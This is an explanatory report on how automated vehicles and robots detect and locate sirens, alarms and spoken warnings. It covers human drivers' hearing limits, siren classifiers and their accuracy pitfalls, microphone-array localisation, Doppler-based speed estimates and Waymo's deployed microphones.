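# How autonomous vehicles and robots handle sirens, alarms and spoken warnings

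## What do sirens, alarms and spoken warnings tell a driver that cameras cannot?

An acoustic warning is any sound that signals danger or calls for a response, such as a siren, alarm, horn, bell or shout. People depend on these sounds most when they cannot see the danger. When an ambulance approaches a junction from a side street, for example, a building on the corner can hide it from a driver on the main road. The driver may not see the ambulance or its flashing lights until both vehicles are almost in the junction, but the sound of the siren carries past the building. Howard, Maddern and Privopoulos (2011), who measured several commercial sirens, described the siren as perhaps the only non-visible means of alerting motorists to an ambulance converging on the same intersection.

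Some of the cars that reach such a junction now have an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that drives the vehicle in place of a human. A robotaxi is a passenger vehicle for hire that an ADS drives with nobody at the wheel. In remote assistance, people elsewhere advise an ADS or talk to those around the vehicle. Robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes also work within earshot of alarms and shouts, though they usually move more slowly and have more time to respond.

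### The time budget

Suppose the ambulance is 100 m from the junction and approaching at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its siren becomes audible. It will arrive in 5 seconds, but the sound takes about 0.3 seconds to cover 100 m, so 4.7 seconds remain when the siren reaches the car. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 m/s², takes 4.6 seconds to stop. That leaves a tenth of a second to recognise the siren, locate it and decide to stop. Braking twice as hard gives the car a little over two seconds more, but is harder on the passengers and whoever is following. There is hardly time to consult a person in a remote assistance centre.

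A hundred metres is also a generous estimate of a siren's audible range. For *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded sirens from moving test cars for the Chinese company Baidu and discarded recordings from beyond 100 m because the siren was hardly perceivable. Drivers want much more notice. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of 309 people from five driving-simulator experiments, who preferred an in-car alert 15 to 20 seconds before an emergency vehicle caught up with them. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, that means 300 to 400 m.

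### What each kind of sound conveys

A siren tells a driver little more than that an emergency vehicle is near, in a hurry and in need of a clear path. The US National Bureau of Standards' *Emergency Vehicle Warning Systems* (1981) describes three common patterns. The "wail" rises and falls 15 to 30 times a minute, the "yelp" does so 160 to 240 times a minute, and the "high-low" alternates between two fixed tones. Crews use all three to get attention, and a listener cannot tell from the pattern what kind of vehicle is coming. Google's catalogue of labelled sounds does have separate categories for police car, ambulance and fire engine sirens, under *Emergency vehicle*, but the Bureau thought that distinction of little value to drivers, who would react in much the same way to any of them. Knowing where the vehicle is and which way it is heading would help far more. For example, according to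 *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles*, a post by the robotaxi company Waymo, a car may pull over for an ambulance coming up behind it but yield at the intersection if the siren is ahead.

A car horn is more urgent than a siren but more ambiguous, because it does not identify who should react. It usually means that a nearby driver has seen a conflict coming or is annoyed. Fire crews also sound air horns as they approach intersections, so a horn can also come from a fire engine responding to an emergency.

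Some warning sounds come from a different place than the danger. A level-crossing bell hangs at the crossing while the train is still some way down the line, so locating the bell does not locate the train. A smoke alarm's sound likewise comes from the detector, so it warns people to leave the building without showing which corridor is on fire. The beeper on a reversing lorry is on the hazard itself, but the difficulty is telling its direction, which matters because the person at risk is behind the lorry. In *Auditory Localization of Backup Alarms* (2011), blindfolded listeners were asked to point out where such alarms were. The study counted front-back confusions, in which a listener hears a sound from behind as coming from in front or the reverse, as a separate type of error.

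A shouted command can carry an instruction, such as "stop", "go back" or "not that way". It conveys more information than a siren or an alarm but is harder to interpret, because the listener has to make out the words, work out whom the speaker means and judge whether the speaker has the authority to give orders. "Back up!" from a firefighter at a hose line calls for a different response from the same words between two people unloading a van.

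### What sound adds to cameras, and what it lacks

Automated vehicles sense their surroundings with cameras, lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) and radar (which does something similar with radio waves). All three work best with a clear path to the object. In city traffic, other vehicles, buildings and trees often block that path, which is the main reason Sun and colleagues give for adding microphones.

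A siren puts out most of its energy near 1,000 Hz, where one wavelength is about 34 cm, long enough for the sound to bend around walls and parked vans. Light has wavelengths below a thousandth of a millimetre, so it casts sharp shadows. Sound can also get round corners by bouncing off walls. In *Hearing What You Cannot See*, Schulz, Mattar and colleagues (2020) used those reflections to detect ordinary traffic, without sirens, at blind corners. They fitted a research car with a microphone array, which is a set of microphones at known positions with software that compares their signals to find where a sound comes from. Their method classified whether a hidden vehicle was coming, and from which side, with an accuracy of 0.92 while the research car stood still. With the car moving, accuracy was 0.84 within a single type of street. A siren is much louder than tyres and an engine, so these results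 are encouraging, but the drop in accuracy matters for any vehicle that has to listen while it drives.

Microphones can pick up things around a corner, which other sensors mostly cannot. Darkness is a weaker reason to use them, because lidar and radar supply their own illumination and still work at night, when cameras struggle. Microphones also pick up sounds that nobody intended as a warning. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer, who are developing what they call The Hearing Car, give the example of children playing out of sight in a quiet street, which an attentive driver would take as a reason to slow down.

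Sound, however, gives little detail about a scene. The reflections that carry a siren round a corner can also make it seem to come from the wall opposite, and wind across the microphones adds noise as the vehicle speeds up. In *An auditory-visual cooperative perception method for honking vehicle localization*, Yuan, Kang and colleagues (2025) attribute the inaccuracy and short range of systems that locate honking cars by sound to such reflections and to background noise. Their method identifies the car's model from its horn, then looks for that model in the camera image. A siren also does not reveal which lane the ambulance is in or whether a second one is following, and microphones cannot detect an ambulance parked across a lane with its lights on and its siren off.

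### How well human drivers hear and locate a siren

Drivers generally have a legal duty to make way for emergency vehicles. In Texas, they must get out of the way of those responding with lights and sirens, according to Click2Houston's *Is your new vehicle so soundproof it’s preventing you from hearing emergency vehicles* (2024). A separate "move over" law covers vehicles stopped with warning lights showing, which drivers identify by sight. Drivers must leave the lane nearest the stopped vehicle or slow to 20 mph below the limit. Every US state has some version of the "move over" law.

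Drivers may not hear a siren in time. For *Summary Report on Emergency Vehicle Sirens*, Jones, Quindry and Rinkinen (1974) put a microphone by the driver's headrest in 23 cars and played noise from a loudspeaker 18 m away. At 1,000 Hz, the closed car body cut the sound by 21 to 35 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold change in acoustic power. They then recorded the noise inside the cars on a drive from an interstate highway to a city avenue, and calculated that a siren would have to reach the outside of the car at 100 to 108 dB to stand out. The stronger electronic sirens could reach 108 dB at 64 m, but the motor-driven mechanical ones fell short of that level even at 16 m. The required level was only a calculation, and the researchers asked for tests with human listeners before anyone redesigned a siren.

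Cars have changed since 1973, and Weibull and colleagues assume that better soundproofing has made sirens less effective. Click2Houston tried to measure the effect with a fire engine's siren that measured 95.2 dB at 50 feet. Inside four cars, it measured between 38.5 and 43.2 dB, with the highest reading in a Tesla Model 3. Because decibels are logarithmic, a drop of more than 50 dB means that the sound's power fell by a factor of more than 100,000, not by half as the reporters concluded. The drop is so much larger than the losses in the 1974 tests that the readings are probably rough.

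A driver may not hear a siren until it is close. Advisory Board (2021), summarising a New York Times report, describes a closed-road trial in which an ambulance with its siren on approached an idling car from 1,500 feet (457 m) away. With the window shut, the radio on and a phone call under way, the driver did not hear the siren until the ambulance was within 283 feet (86 m). The National Bureau of Standards cites earlier work in which the effective distance ranged from under 3 m to 135 m, depending on the windows, the surroundings and the angle of approach, and was typically 38 m or less. According to Fire Engineering's *Apparatus Siren Limitations and Intersection Crashes*, a siren must reach the window at 110 dB to warn a driver at highway speed with the radio on, and most sirens average about 124 dB at 10 feet (3 m). If the level falls by 6 dB with each doubling of distance, as it does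 in the open, it drops to 110 dB at about 15 m.

| Source | Situation inside the car | Distance | Warning at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board | Idling, window shut, radio on, phone call | 86 m | 4.3 s |
| Jones and colleagues | Moving, windows shut, one of the stronger electronic sirens | 64 m | 3.2 s |
| National Bureau of Standards | Typical upper figure across several situations | 38 m | 1.9 s |
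| Fire Engineering | Highway speed, radio on | about 15 m | 0.8 s |

Drivers are worse still at telling where the siren is. In *Untersuchung der Richtungsortung von akustischen Warneinrichtungen für bevorrechtigte Wegebenutzer im Innenraum*, Mändl and Schafberger (2015) sat 75 people in three parked cars inside a ring of eight loudspeakers and played them a recorded police siren. The average error was about 41 degrees. Listeners picked a loudspeaker next to the correct one more often than the correct one. When the siren came from directly to the right, they were more likely to be off by 90 degrees than to answer correctly. Mändl and Schafberger concluded that an emergency driver at a junction cannot rely on drivers in crossing traffic to locate the siren by sound alone.

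Achtemeier, Craig and colleagues (2020), in *Superior side sound localisation performance in a full-chassis driving simulator*, found something similar with 29 people in a complete Ford car body. Their listeners correctly located 25.3% of outside sounds and 23.9% of car horns, while rating their confidence at around 60 out of 100. However, the German listeners did badly with sounds from the sides and well with sounds from the front, and the American listeners did the opposite. The equipment may account for some of this difference, because the American team created its side sounds by blending two loudspeakers, and its simulator had a shortened front end with a metal plate across it.

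The car body probably explains much of the error. Mändl and Schafberger found that it removed nearly all of the siren above 4 or 5 kHz and left mainly the part between 2 and 4 kHz. People locate low sounds by the difference in arrival time between the two ears and high sounds by the difference in loudness. They locate sounds between 2 and 4 kHz poorly, according to *Measuring “Where”*, a comparison of methods for testing spatial hearing. Microphones on the outside of a vehicle avoid the muffling, so matching a human driver at locating sirens is a low standard for a machine.

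### From hearing to acting

The National Bureau of Standards divided the driver's task into five responses: sense the signal, notice it, interpret it, decide what to do and perform the action. For a machine, it makes sense to combine the first two into detection and add a separate step for locating the signal, since the right manoeuvre depends on where it comes from. The machine would then detect, locate, interpret, decide and act.

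At the junction with the hidden ambulance, detecting the siren means picking it out of the traffic noise. Failing to detect a real warning is a miss, and detecting a warning when there is none is a false alarm. Locating the siren means working out that it is up the side street, not behind the car. Interpreting it means concluding that the ambulance is coming this way and will cross the car's path. Deciding means choosing whether to stop short of the junction, clear it quickly or pull over, and acting means doing so while there is still time.

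People fail at the later steps too. Advisory Board describes some drivers who have clearly noticed an emergency vehicle but stop directly in front of it. False alarms can also worsen a driver's decisions long afterwards. Weibull and colleagues gave 80 drivers in-car alerts about approaching ambulances and police cars. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the next real emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for those whose first alert was genuine.

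A car that rolls into a junction in front of an ambulance may have missed the siren, wrongly located it behind the car, or attributed it to another street. It may also have tried to clear the junction but moved too slowly. A witness would report only that the car failed to give way, so finding the cause requires the recorded sound and the software's logs.

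## How does a machine recognise a siren and work out where it is?

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, which a computer measures many thousands of times a second. In Baidu's test cars, Sun and colleagues took 48,000 measurements a second from each microphone channel. These measurements show how loud the street is from moment to moment, but pitch, which sets a siren apart from traffic, is much harder to read from them. Most detectors therefore first convert the signal into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The brightness of each point shows how much energy the sound has at that frequency and moment.

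### From spectrogram to classifier

To draw the picture, software cuts the signal into short slices and uses the Fourier transform to calculate the energy at each frequency in each slice. Each slice becomes one column. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (John and Dabaja, 2026) uses about 43 columns a second and groups the frequencies into 128 bands, so a ten-second clip becomes a picture 128 cells high and about 430 wide. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wider at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. A wail appears as a line that rises and falls slowly, a yelp as a tight zigzag, and a high-low siren as two alternating flat bars. Engines and tyres spread their energy over many frequencies and appear as a smear.

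A 64-millisecond slice of audio can separate tones about 16 Hz apart. A longer slice can separate tones that are closer together, but it blurs a yelp, which can complete a cycle in a quarter of a second.

The second stage is a classifier, usually a convolutional neural network, a design first developed for photographs. It passes small grids of numbers over the picture, and each grid responds strongly to a particular local pattern, such as a short rising line. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. During training, the software compares the network's output with the correct label for thousands of clips and adjusts the numbers in the grids to reduce the error. John and Dabaja use a newer design, the transformer, which cuts the picture into 864 small patches and relates every patch to every other, so it can connect a rising line with a similar one several seconds later.

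Giacomelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *From Large-scale Audio Tagging to Real-Time Explainable Emergency Vehicle Sirens Detection*, examined which parts of the spectrogram influenced a convolutional network's output for one wail and one yelp. The early layers responded to the rise, peak and fall of the wail's pitch, and deeper layers responded to longer stretches of the pattern. The test covered only two clips, but it suggests that the network was using the siren's pitch pattern rather than incidental background sound.

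The system outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses the threshold above which a sound counts as a siren. Precision is the share of detections that are real sirens, and recall is the share of real sirens that the system detects. In tests by Giacomelli and colleagues, raising the threshold increased precision to as much as 95% but lowered recall. Many papers combine the two measures into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is high only when both are high.

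### Following the pitch directly

At the National Bureau of Standards' rates for the common siren patterns, one wail lasts 2 to 4 seconds and one yelp about a third of a second. The two recordings that Giacomelli and colleagues examined were slower, with wails of 4 to 6 seconds and yelps of half a second. A detector that analyses half a second of sound at a time can therefore capture a whole yelp, but only a short part of a wail's rise or fall in pitch.

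Because a siren is a simple artificial sound, a machine can also track its pitch without computing a spectrogram. Early versions ran on cheap microcontrollers. A review by Giacomelli and colleagues describes one that detected tones at 392 and 660 Hz, which suits only certain European high-low sirens.

Damiano, Dietzen and van Waterschoot (2024), in *Frequency Tracking Features for Data-Efficient Deep Siren Identification*, built a more general tracker. It uses a notch filter, which removes a very narrow band of frequencies and lets everything else through. After every audio sample, the filter shifts its notch towards the position that would remove the most energy. When a siren is sounding, the notch follows the strongest tone up and down, and the record of its position is the siren's melody. A second measurement gives the share of the sound's power that the notch takes out:

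power ratio = (power before the filter − power after the filter) / power before the filter

If the power is 10 units before the filter and 2 after it, the ratio is 0.8 and a single tone dominates the sound. In ordinary traffic the notch wanders and the ratio stays low. A car horn or a held musical note can also raise the ratio, so a small neural network makes the final decision from both the ratio and the shape of the pitch curve. The tracker therefore replaces the spectrogram, but the system still needs a classifier.

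Damiano and colleagues compared the tracker with a conventional spectrogram network seven times its size. They trained both systems on 80% of the 627 siren and 421 traffic recordings they took from the public sireNNet collection. On recordings held back from the same collection, both reached an F1 of 98.3%. On 210 files from another collection, LSSiren, the tracker scored 86.0% and the spectrogram network 78.7%.

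Adding more than 800 sireNNet recordings to the original nine training recordings raised the spectrogram network's score on sireNNet from 86.8% to 98.3%, but raised its score on LSSiren, initially 78.3%, by less than half a point. From the added recordings, it evidently learned mostly about that collection rather than about sirens. The tracker gained more on LSSiren, from 83.6% to 86.0%, probably because it discards the background before the network can learn it.

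### Baidu's system on the road

Most of this research uses clips from the internet, but Sun and colleagues recorded from cars in city traffic, and their system estimates a siren's direction and distance as well as detecting it. An earlier project, *Listening for Sirens* (2018), used two microphones to detect sirens and estimate their direction. It separated the siren from the noise in a spectrogram with software for separating objects in images. According to Giacomelli and colleagues, its median direction error was 2.5 degrees, but it needed 2.5 seconds of sound, which is over half the time available in the junction example.

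The Baidu team used half-second audio clips. They placed two four-channel microphone units, each costing under $100, at the rear of the roof as a compromise between sound quality and wind noise. Tracking a real ambulance would have been impractical, so they fitted a siren to a second test car that measured its own location to the centimetre. Software could then calculate the true direction and distance of the siren for every clip. They collected 20 hours of driving with the siren and 10 hours without, filtered out everything below 500 Hz and above 1,800 Hz, and trained a network with one branch for the raw signal and another for spectrogram features. The network took about 50 milliseconds to produce a result.

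| Distance to siren | Sirens detected | Mean direction error | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 100% | 23.5° | 5.5 m |
| 20–30 m | 99.6% | 13.6° | 10.2 m |
| 40–50 m | 98.5% | 26.3° | 11.1 m |
| 60–70 m | 96.0% | 35.6° | 10.7 m |
| 90–100 m | 95.2% | 59.1° | 34.0 m |

The system could detect a siren much farther away than it could usefully locate it. At 90 to 100 m, its mean direction error was 59 degrees, which gives only a rough indication of direction, since random guessing would give a mean error of 90 degrees. Within 50 m, its errors were smaller than the 41-degree average that Mändl and Schafberger measured for people in parked cars, but an ambulance travelling at 20 m/s covers 50 m in 2.5 seconds. The error also rises at very short range, because the angle to a passing vehicle changes a lot in half a second.

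The network was weaker at avoiding false alarms. Its best version classified 94.4% of all clips correctly, which is lower than its recall at any distance. It must therefore have made most of its mistakes on clips without a siren, and wrongly flagged more than 5% of them. A new, overlapping clip began every 0.17 seconds in the recordings, so a car could not sensibly brake for each detection. Accuracy fell to 89.4% when a single network did all three tasks.

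Sun and colleagues tested the system on recordings made on different days from the training recordings. But they supplied the siren themselves, so the tests show how well the system handles new traffic noise and give little evidence of how well it would handle other sirens.

### Why high accuracy figures often fail to carry over

Giacomelli and colleagues reviewed nine siren detectors, eight of which had reported accuracies between 91% and 100%. The 100% came from a collection of only 600 clips. The 91% came from a system tested on 10,000 spectrograms, but its developers had made these by mixing three recordings of each type of siren with five recordings of London street noise. The test spectrograms were therefore bound to share source recordings with the training spectrograms. On continuous audio, the same system recognised between 48.5% and 70.7% of the sounds.

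Near-duplicates cause a similar problem in sireNNet. Its largest test set contains both original clips and artificially altered copies, so a network can be tested on almost the same siren several times. Damiano and colleagues left out the copies because they were artificially generated, and still found a large drop in performance on LSSiren.

Giacomelli and colleagues built their own detector from a general sound recogniser trained on AudioSet, Google's catalogue of labelled YouTube clips. At first, the recogniser was no better than chance at telling emergency vehicles from traffic and other alarms. After further training on 11,220 selected clips, it was 90.5% accurate on unseen clips from the same selection and 80.0% accurate on LSSiren. In a collection with 55 sirens among 3,948 clips, it detected 69% of the sirens, but only 16% of its detections were correct, mainly because sirens were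 so rare.

Adding the other collections to the training data had mixed results. Accuracy on LSSiren rose to 97.7%, but recall fell from 90% to 69% on the AudioSet selection, and from 82% to 24% on a version of that selection with added noise and shifts in time. The broader training had made the detector less likely to report a siren, so it missed about three-quarters of the sirens in the harder clips.

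The labels are also unreliable. The detector gave no confident response to 287 of the 1,025 AudioSet clips labelled as containing emergency vehicles. The researchers listened to those 287 clips and heard no emergency vehicle in 182 of them. A low score can reflect a bad label, and a network trained on such labels learns from wrong examples.

A car also has to detect sirens in a continuous stream of sound, which is harder than classifying a finished clip. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Emergency Vehicle Siren Detection with Efficient CNNs on Embedded Hardware*, ran the detector on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer, in steps of about 0.3 seconds. With mislabelled clips excluded, their best version classified 76% of moments correctly, but its F1 score was only 30% when each detection had to match a whole siren event. This test is stricter than a car needs,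 because a siren split into three detections counts as several errors even though a driver would have had the warning. An hour of city sound without sirens produced no false detections.

The software averages its score over three steps to suppress brief false alarms. This takes 0.9 seconds, nearly a fifth of the 4.7 seconds available in the junction example. Giordano and colleagues point out that waiting for several positive steps could be a serious problem if the siren is audible only briefly.

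Some sounds would be difficult to recognise even with perfect labels. Damiano and colleagues note that sirens vary strongly between countries. Baidu's filter, for example, would remove the 392 Hz tone of the European siren mentioned earlier, but not its overtones at 784 and 1,176 Hz. A network trained only on wails and yelps may also fail to recognise two alternating tones as a warning.

A classifier may correctly recognise a siren in a song or a news broadcast even though there is no emergency vehicle nearby. If the music comes from a neighbouring car with its windows open, the spectrogram can look like that of a distant ambulance. The recording could even include the change in pitch of a passing ambulance. The direction of the sound is a better clue, because the sound will keep coming from the neighbouring car.

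Telling types of emergency vehicle apart is harder still. John and Dabaja tested their transformer on 281 AudioSet clips of ambulances, fire engines, police cars and ordinary roads. It chose the right category for 66.6% of them using sound and video, 10.4 percentage points more than with sound alone. Its accuracy on new clips would probably be lower, because they chose the version of the network that did best on the test clips. But confusing an ambulance with a fire engine would rarely change what a driver should do.

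Better driving data would help with several of these problems, but *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes current driving datasets as overwhelmingly devoted to cameras, lidar and radar. Systems trained on these datasets therefore get little exposure to sirens from hidden vehicles or to shouted warnings.

### Direction from a difference in arrival time

Suppose two microphones sit side by side across a car's roof. Sound from straight ahead reaches both at once. Sound from the right reaches the right-hand microphone first and then has to travel a little farther to the left-hand one. When the source is tens of metres away, its wavefronts are almost flat by the time they arrive, so the extra distance is one side of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the line between the microphones. That distance is equal to spacing × sin(angle), with the angle measured from straight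 ahead. It is also equal to the speed of sound, c, multiplied by the delay. Setting the two equal gives

sin(angle) = c × delay / spacing

If a siren's sound reaches one of two microphones 1.5 m apart 2.19 milliseconds before the other, it travels an extra 0.75 m to the farther microphone, assuming a speed of sound of 343 m/s. This is half the spacing, and the angle whose sine is one half is 30 degrees. Temperature changes the speed of sound but has little effect on the calculated direction. At freezing point, where sound travels at about 331 m/s, the same delay corresponds to 29 degrees.

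Software finds the delay by sliding one recording along the other until the two match best. With more than two microphones, it can test many possible directions and choose the one that gives the best match across all pairs of microphones.

A machine locates a siren less precisely when the sound comes from the side, which is where a hidden vehicle is likely to be at a junction. At 48,000 samples a second, sound travels about 7 mm between samples. An error of one sample shifts the estimated bearing by 0.3 degrees for a siren straight ahead, but by 1.6 degrees for one 80 degrees to the side, because the delay between microphones hardly varies with angle there. Xu and Sankar (2026) make the same point about a 56-microphone roof array in *Evidence of Absence*. As a source moves round to the side, its exact bearing becomes impossible to determine, although the array can still detect the source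 and which side it is on.

With only two microphones, a machine also cannot determine whether a siren is in front or behind. A siren 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead and one 30 degrees to the right of straight behind produce the same delay, because sin(30°) = sin(150°). A third microphone, placed off the line through the first two, lets the machine distinguish them.

Placing the microphones farther apart makes the angle more precise but can make the direction of a steady tone ambiguous. A 1,000 Hz tone repeats every millisecond, so a delay of 2.19 milliseconds between the microphones looks the same as one of 1.19 or 0.19. With microphones 1.5 m apart, the delay can be up to 4.37 milliseconds in either direction. Nine delays in that range fit the tone equally well, and they correspond to directions from 61 degrees left to 73 degrees right, not counting the mirror images behind the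 car.

To avoid this ambiguity, the microphones must be no more than half a wavelength apart, which is 17 cm at 1,000 Hz. The array that Xu and Sankar used has an average spacing of 8.8 cm and avoids the ambiguity up to about 1,900 Hz. A siren's changing pitch also helps, because the false delays shift as the frequency changes while the true one stays the same. With widely spaced microphones, a wail or yelp is therefore easier to locate than one long tone of a high-low siren.

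Comparing loudness instead of arrival time is simpler but works only at close range. In *Direction Estimation of Sound Sources Using Microphone Arrays and Signal Strength*, Ali Pour and Habibzadeh (2025) used three microphones to find the direction of a phone to within 5 to 7 degrees, after discarding outliers. The phone was 35 cm from the centre of the device, much closer to one microphone than to the others. For a siren 50 m away, the level at microphones 30 cm apart would differ by about 0.05 decibels, too little to detect over street noise.

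### Distance and approach speed

Arrival times give a siren's direction, but they give almost no information about its distance when it is far away. Loudness is a poor guide to distance because a quiet siren may be far away, behind a building or a weaker model. This is one reason Baidu's distance errors are so large.

A machine can do better by listening for change. As an ambulance approaches, each successive wave has less distance to cover and arrives slightly early, which raises the pitch. *Teaching Physical Awareness to LLMs through Sounds* (2025) models this Doppler effect as a travel time that changes as the source moves. For a source heading straight towards a stationary listener at speed v,

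frequency heard = frequency emitted × c / (c − v)

If an ambulance drives directly towards a stationary microphone at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a 1,000 Hz tone from its siren arrives at about 1,079 Hz (1,000 × 343 / 318, taking the speed of sound as 343 m/s). Once the ambulance is moving directly away, the tone falls to about 932 Hz.

Estimating a siren's speed from its pitch is difficult when the emitted frequency is unknown. A wail changes pitch anyway, so a single reading of 1,079 Hz does not show whether the siren is moving. A high-low siren of a known type is easier. If its tones should be 392 and 660 Hz and the microphones pick up 423 and 712 Hz, both have risen by 7.9%, which means the siren is approaching at 25 m/s. Without a known reference, the software has to track how the pattern shifts over time.

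Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons for missed detections at long range. The better one is that the siren's signal is weaker among the same noise. The other is that the Doppler effect lowers a siren's pitch with distance, but the shift depends on speed, not distance.

Xu and Sankar describe a way to estimate time to arrival from loudness alone. Sound energy from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so as the source approaches, the logarithm of the energy rises at a rate of

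2 / (time to arrival)

If a vehicle is 60 m away and approaching at 20 m/s, it will arrive in 3 seconds, and its sound should be getting louder by about 2.9 decibels a second. The arrival time can be calculated from that rate alone, without knowing the distance or the original loudness. A wall that blocks a constant share of the sound doesn't change the result. But a vehicle emerging from behind a building would get louder both because it is approaching and because less of its sound is blocked, so the estimated arrival time would be too early. In the city recordings that Xu and Sankar tested, neither method provided much usable evidence of approach speed.

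### Microphones on a real car

The direction formula requires the exact positions of the microphones. Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, developed a way to measure these positions on a full-size van with eight microphones low on its body, up to 4.9 m apart. They burst 80 balloons around the van. The van's lidar located each balloon, its cameras recorded when the balloon vanished, and every microphone picked up the bang. Software then searched for the microphone positions that best fit all the arrival times.

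The predicted and measured path lengths differed by 6.37 cm on average (root mean square) for balloons left out of the calculation, close to the 6.07 cm that the team expected from timing noise alone. The team had no independent survey accurate enough to check the microphone positions themselves, so 6.37 cm should not be read as the error in each position. To test whether the calculated positions were good enough, someone carried a loudspeaker around the stationary van at a distance of 6 to 10 m. The median direction error was 1.9 degrees, and it rose to 5.5 degrees when the team added a one-centimetre error to each microphone position in the software.

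The van's body was a bigger problem than the microphones. It blocked the direct path between balloon and microphone for half of the pairs, so the sound had to bend around the van and arrived late, by the equivalent of about 12 cm of travel. Discarding these late arrivals made the calibration much worse, because they were the only measurements of the array from the far side. Seegert and colleagues got the best results by keeping the late arrivals but giving less weight to quiet signals.

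They also found echoes that were louder than the direct sound, even on open ground. With a balloon pop, the software could avoid being misled by these echoes by using the earliest arrival. A siren has no single sharp start, so its echoes overlap with the sound still coming directly from the vehicle. Between tall buildings, the strongest match may therefore be an echo, and the error can last until the vehicles' positions relative to the buildings change.

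A moving car adds wind and tyre noise. Wind noise is mostly a low rumble, and a filter can remove the part below about 500 Hz. Tyre noise is harder to filter out. Xu and Sankar found that vehicle sounds stand out most clearly from the background between 300 and 1,800 Hz, nearly the same band that Baidu kept for sirens. Putting the microphones inside the cabin would shelter them from the wind, but the car's soundproofing would muffle the siren and the microphones would also pick up the radio.

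In *AcousticBEV*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how performance changes with speed. Their system locates nearby moving vehicles, mainly from their ordinary noise, and is not a siren detector. They mounted 32 microphones around the roof of a car and collected 4,980 samples in Delft, the Netherlands, with the car stationary and moving at up to 50 km/h. A lidar supplied the true positions. The network had to mark each vehicle within 30 m on an overhead map, using a tenth of a second of sound. An answer counted as correct only if it was within 5 degrees and 5 m of the true position.

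The system's F1 score was 47.7% in easy scenes, with at most one vehicle, and 45.1% in difficult scenes, with two or three. Its correct detections had average errors below 2 degrees and 2 m, but it sometimes missed a vehicle, marked one twice or reported one on an empty road. The F1 score was 47.5% with the car standing still, 43.1% at 30 km/h and 36.7% at 50 km/h. It was higher at 10 km/h than at a standstill, but the 10 km/h figure comes from only two scenes.

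The learned system was only slightly better than beamforming at finding direction alone, scoring 56.3% against 53.8% in easy scenes. Beamforming is a decades-old method that compares the sound energy arriving from each direction. The learned system's advantage was much larger when it also had to estimate distance, but Liu and colleagues compared it only with other learned methods on that task. Sirens are louder, so a siren detector should do better at these speeds, but 30 m is far too short a range for the warning a car needs from an ambulance.

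### Hearing vehicles hidden round corners

The blind-corner experiments by Schulz and colleagues used 56 microphones on the roof of a Toyota Prius. A passing vehicle's loudest sound is usually its tyres on the road, so the method does not depend on engine noise and could in principle work for electric cars. The team expected later versions to need only a few microphones, placed around the vehicle.

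Xu and Sankar combined recordings from this array with information from the camera. When a vehicle is audible but not visible, their software weighs whether a vehicle is behind an obstacle, the camera has missed one in plain view, or the sound is spurious. Not seeing a vehicle counts as evidence that one is hidden only to the extent that the camera would normally have detected it in plain view.

Suppose the microphones pick up a siren but the camera detects no emergency vehicle. To simplify, assume the siren comes from a real vehicle, and that a hidden vehicle and a visible one were equally likely beforehand and would sound the same. If the camera misses 5% of visible vehicles, the probability that this one is hidden is 1 / (1 + 0.05), or 95%. If it misses 90%, as it might in heavy fog, the probability falls to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 53%. The vehicle is still there in fog, but the software has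 less reason to conclude that a building is hiding it.

The method warned of the hidden vehicle an average of 1.7 seconds before it came into view. It detected about as many vehicles as a comparable version of the earlier method, with 42% fewer false alarms. When Xu and Sankar degraded the camera image in stages, their measure of hazard awareness fell to 0.03 with vision alone but stayed above 0.87 with sound included.

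Braking hard, at 6 m/s², for 1.7 seconds would slow a car travelling at 50 km/h by about 37 km/h. However, the listening car in these recordings was standing still, and Xu and Sankar consider the noise of a moving car the main obstacle to using the method on the road. Their software also recognised vehicle sounds less accurately at a junction that was not in its training data. They designed it to output a warning with a probability and leave the decision to brake to the driver.

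## What do automated vehicles do when they hear a siren or are spoken to?

A robotaxi has no driver, so its software has to choose a manoeuvre when it detects a siren. Most public information about this comes from the companies' own blog posts, privacy notices and guides for police and fire crews. These describe what the engineers intended, but not how many sirens the vehicles detect in traffic. The US has no federal performance standards for such vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026).

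### Microphones on vehicles in service

In 2017 Waymo held a test day with the police and fire services of Chandler, Arizona. Police cars, motorcycles, ambulances, fire engines and a few undercover vehicles followed, passed and led Waymo's minivans, whose sensors recorded them at various speeds, distances and angles. The aim was to collect training examples, not to measure how well the minivans responded. Waymo announced that its minivans could now hear twice as far as with the previous sensors, but didn't give either distance. An early Waymo safety report, quoted by Police Magazine, put the range at "up to hundreds of feet". For a car travelling at 20 m/s, that could mean 4.6 seconds of warning (at 300 feet), which is barely enough time to stop, or nearly 14 seconds (at 900 feet), which is plenty.

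Waymo's current, sixth-generation system has several outside microphones around the sensor dome. Waymo (2026) placed them there to help locate sirens and to limit wind noise at high speed, and says they also help detect railway crossings. It says the system can "often" identify which way a siren is travelling before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The system entered public service in May 2026 in a new vehicle, the Ojai.

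Waymo must have enough data to replace "often" with a number. In an older post, Waymo reported that its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles. By February 2026, they had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. If that rate held, they had about two million such encounters, and a system that missed 1% of them would have missed 20,000.

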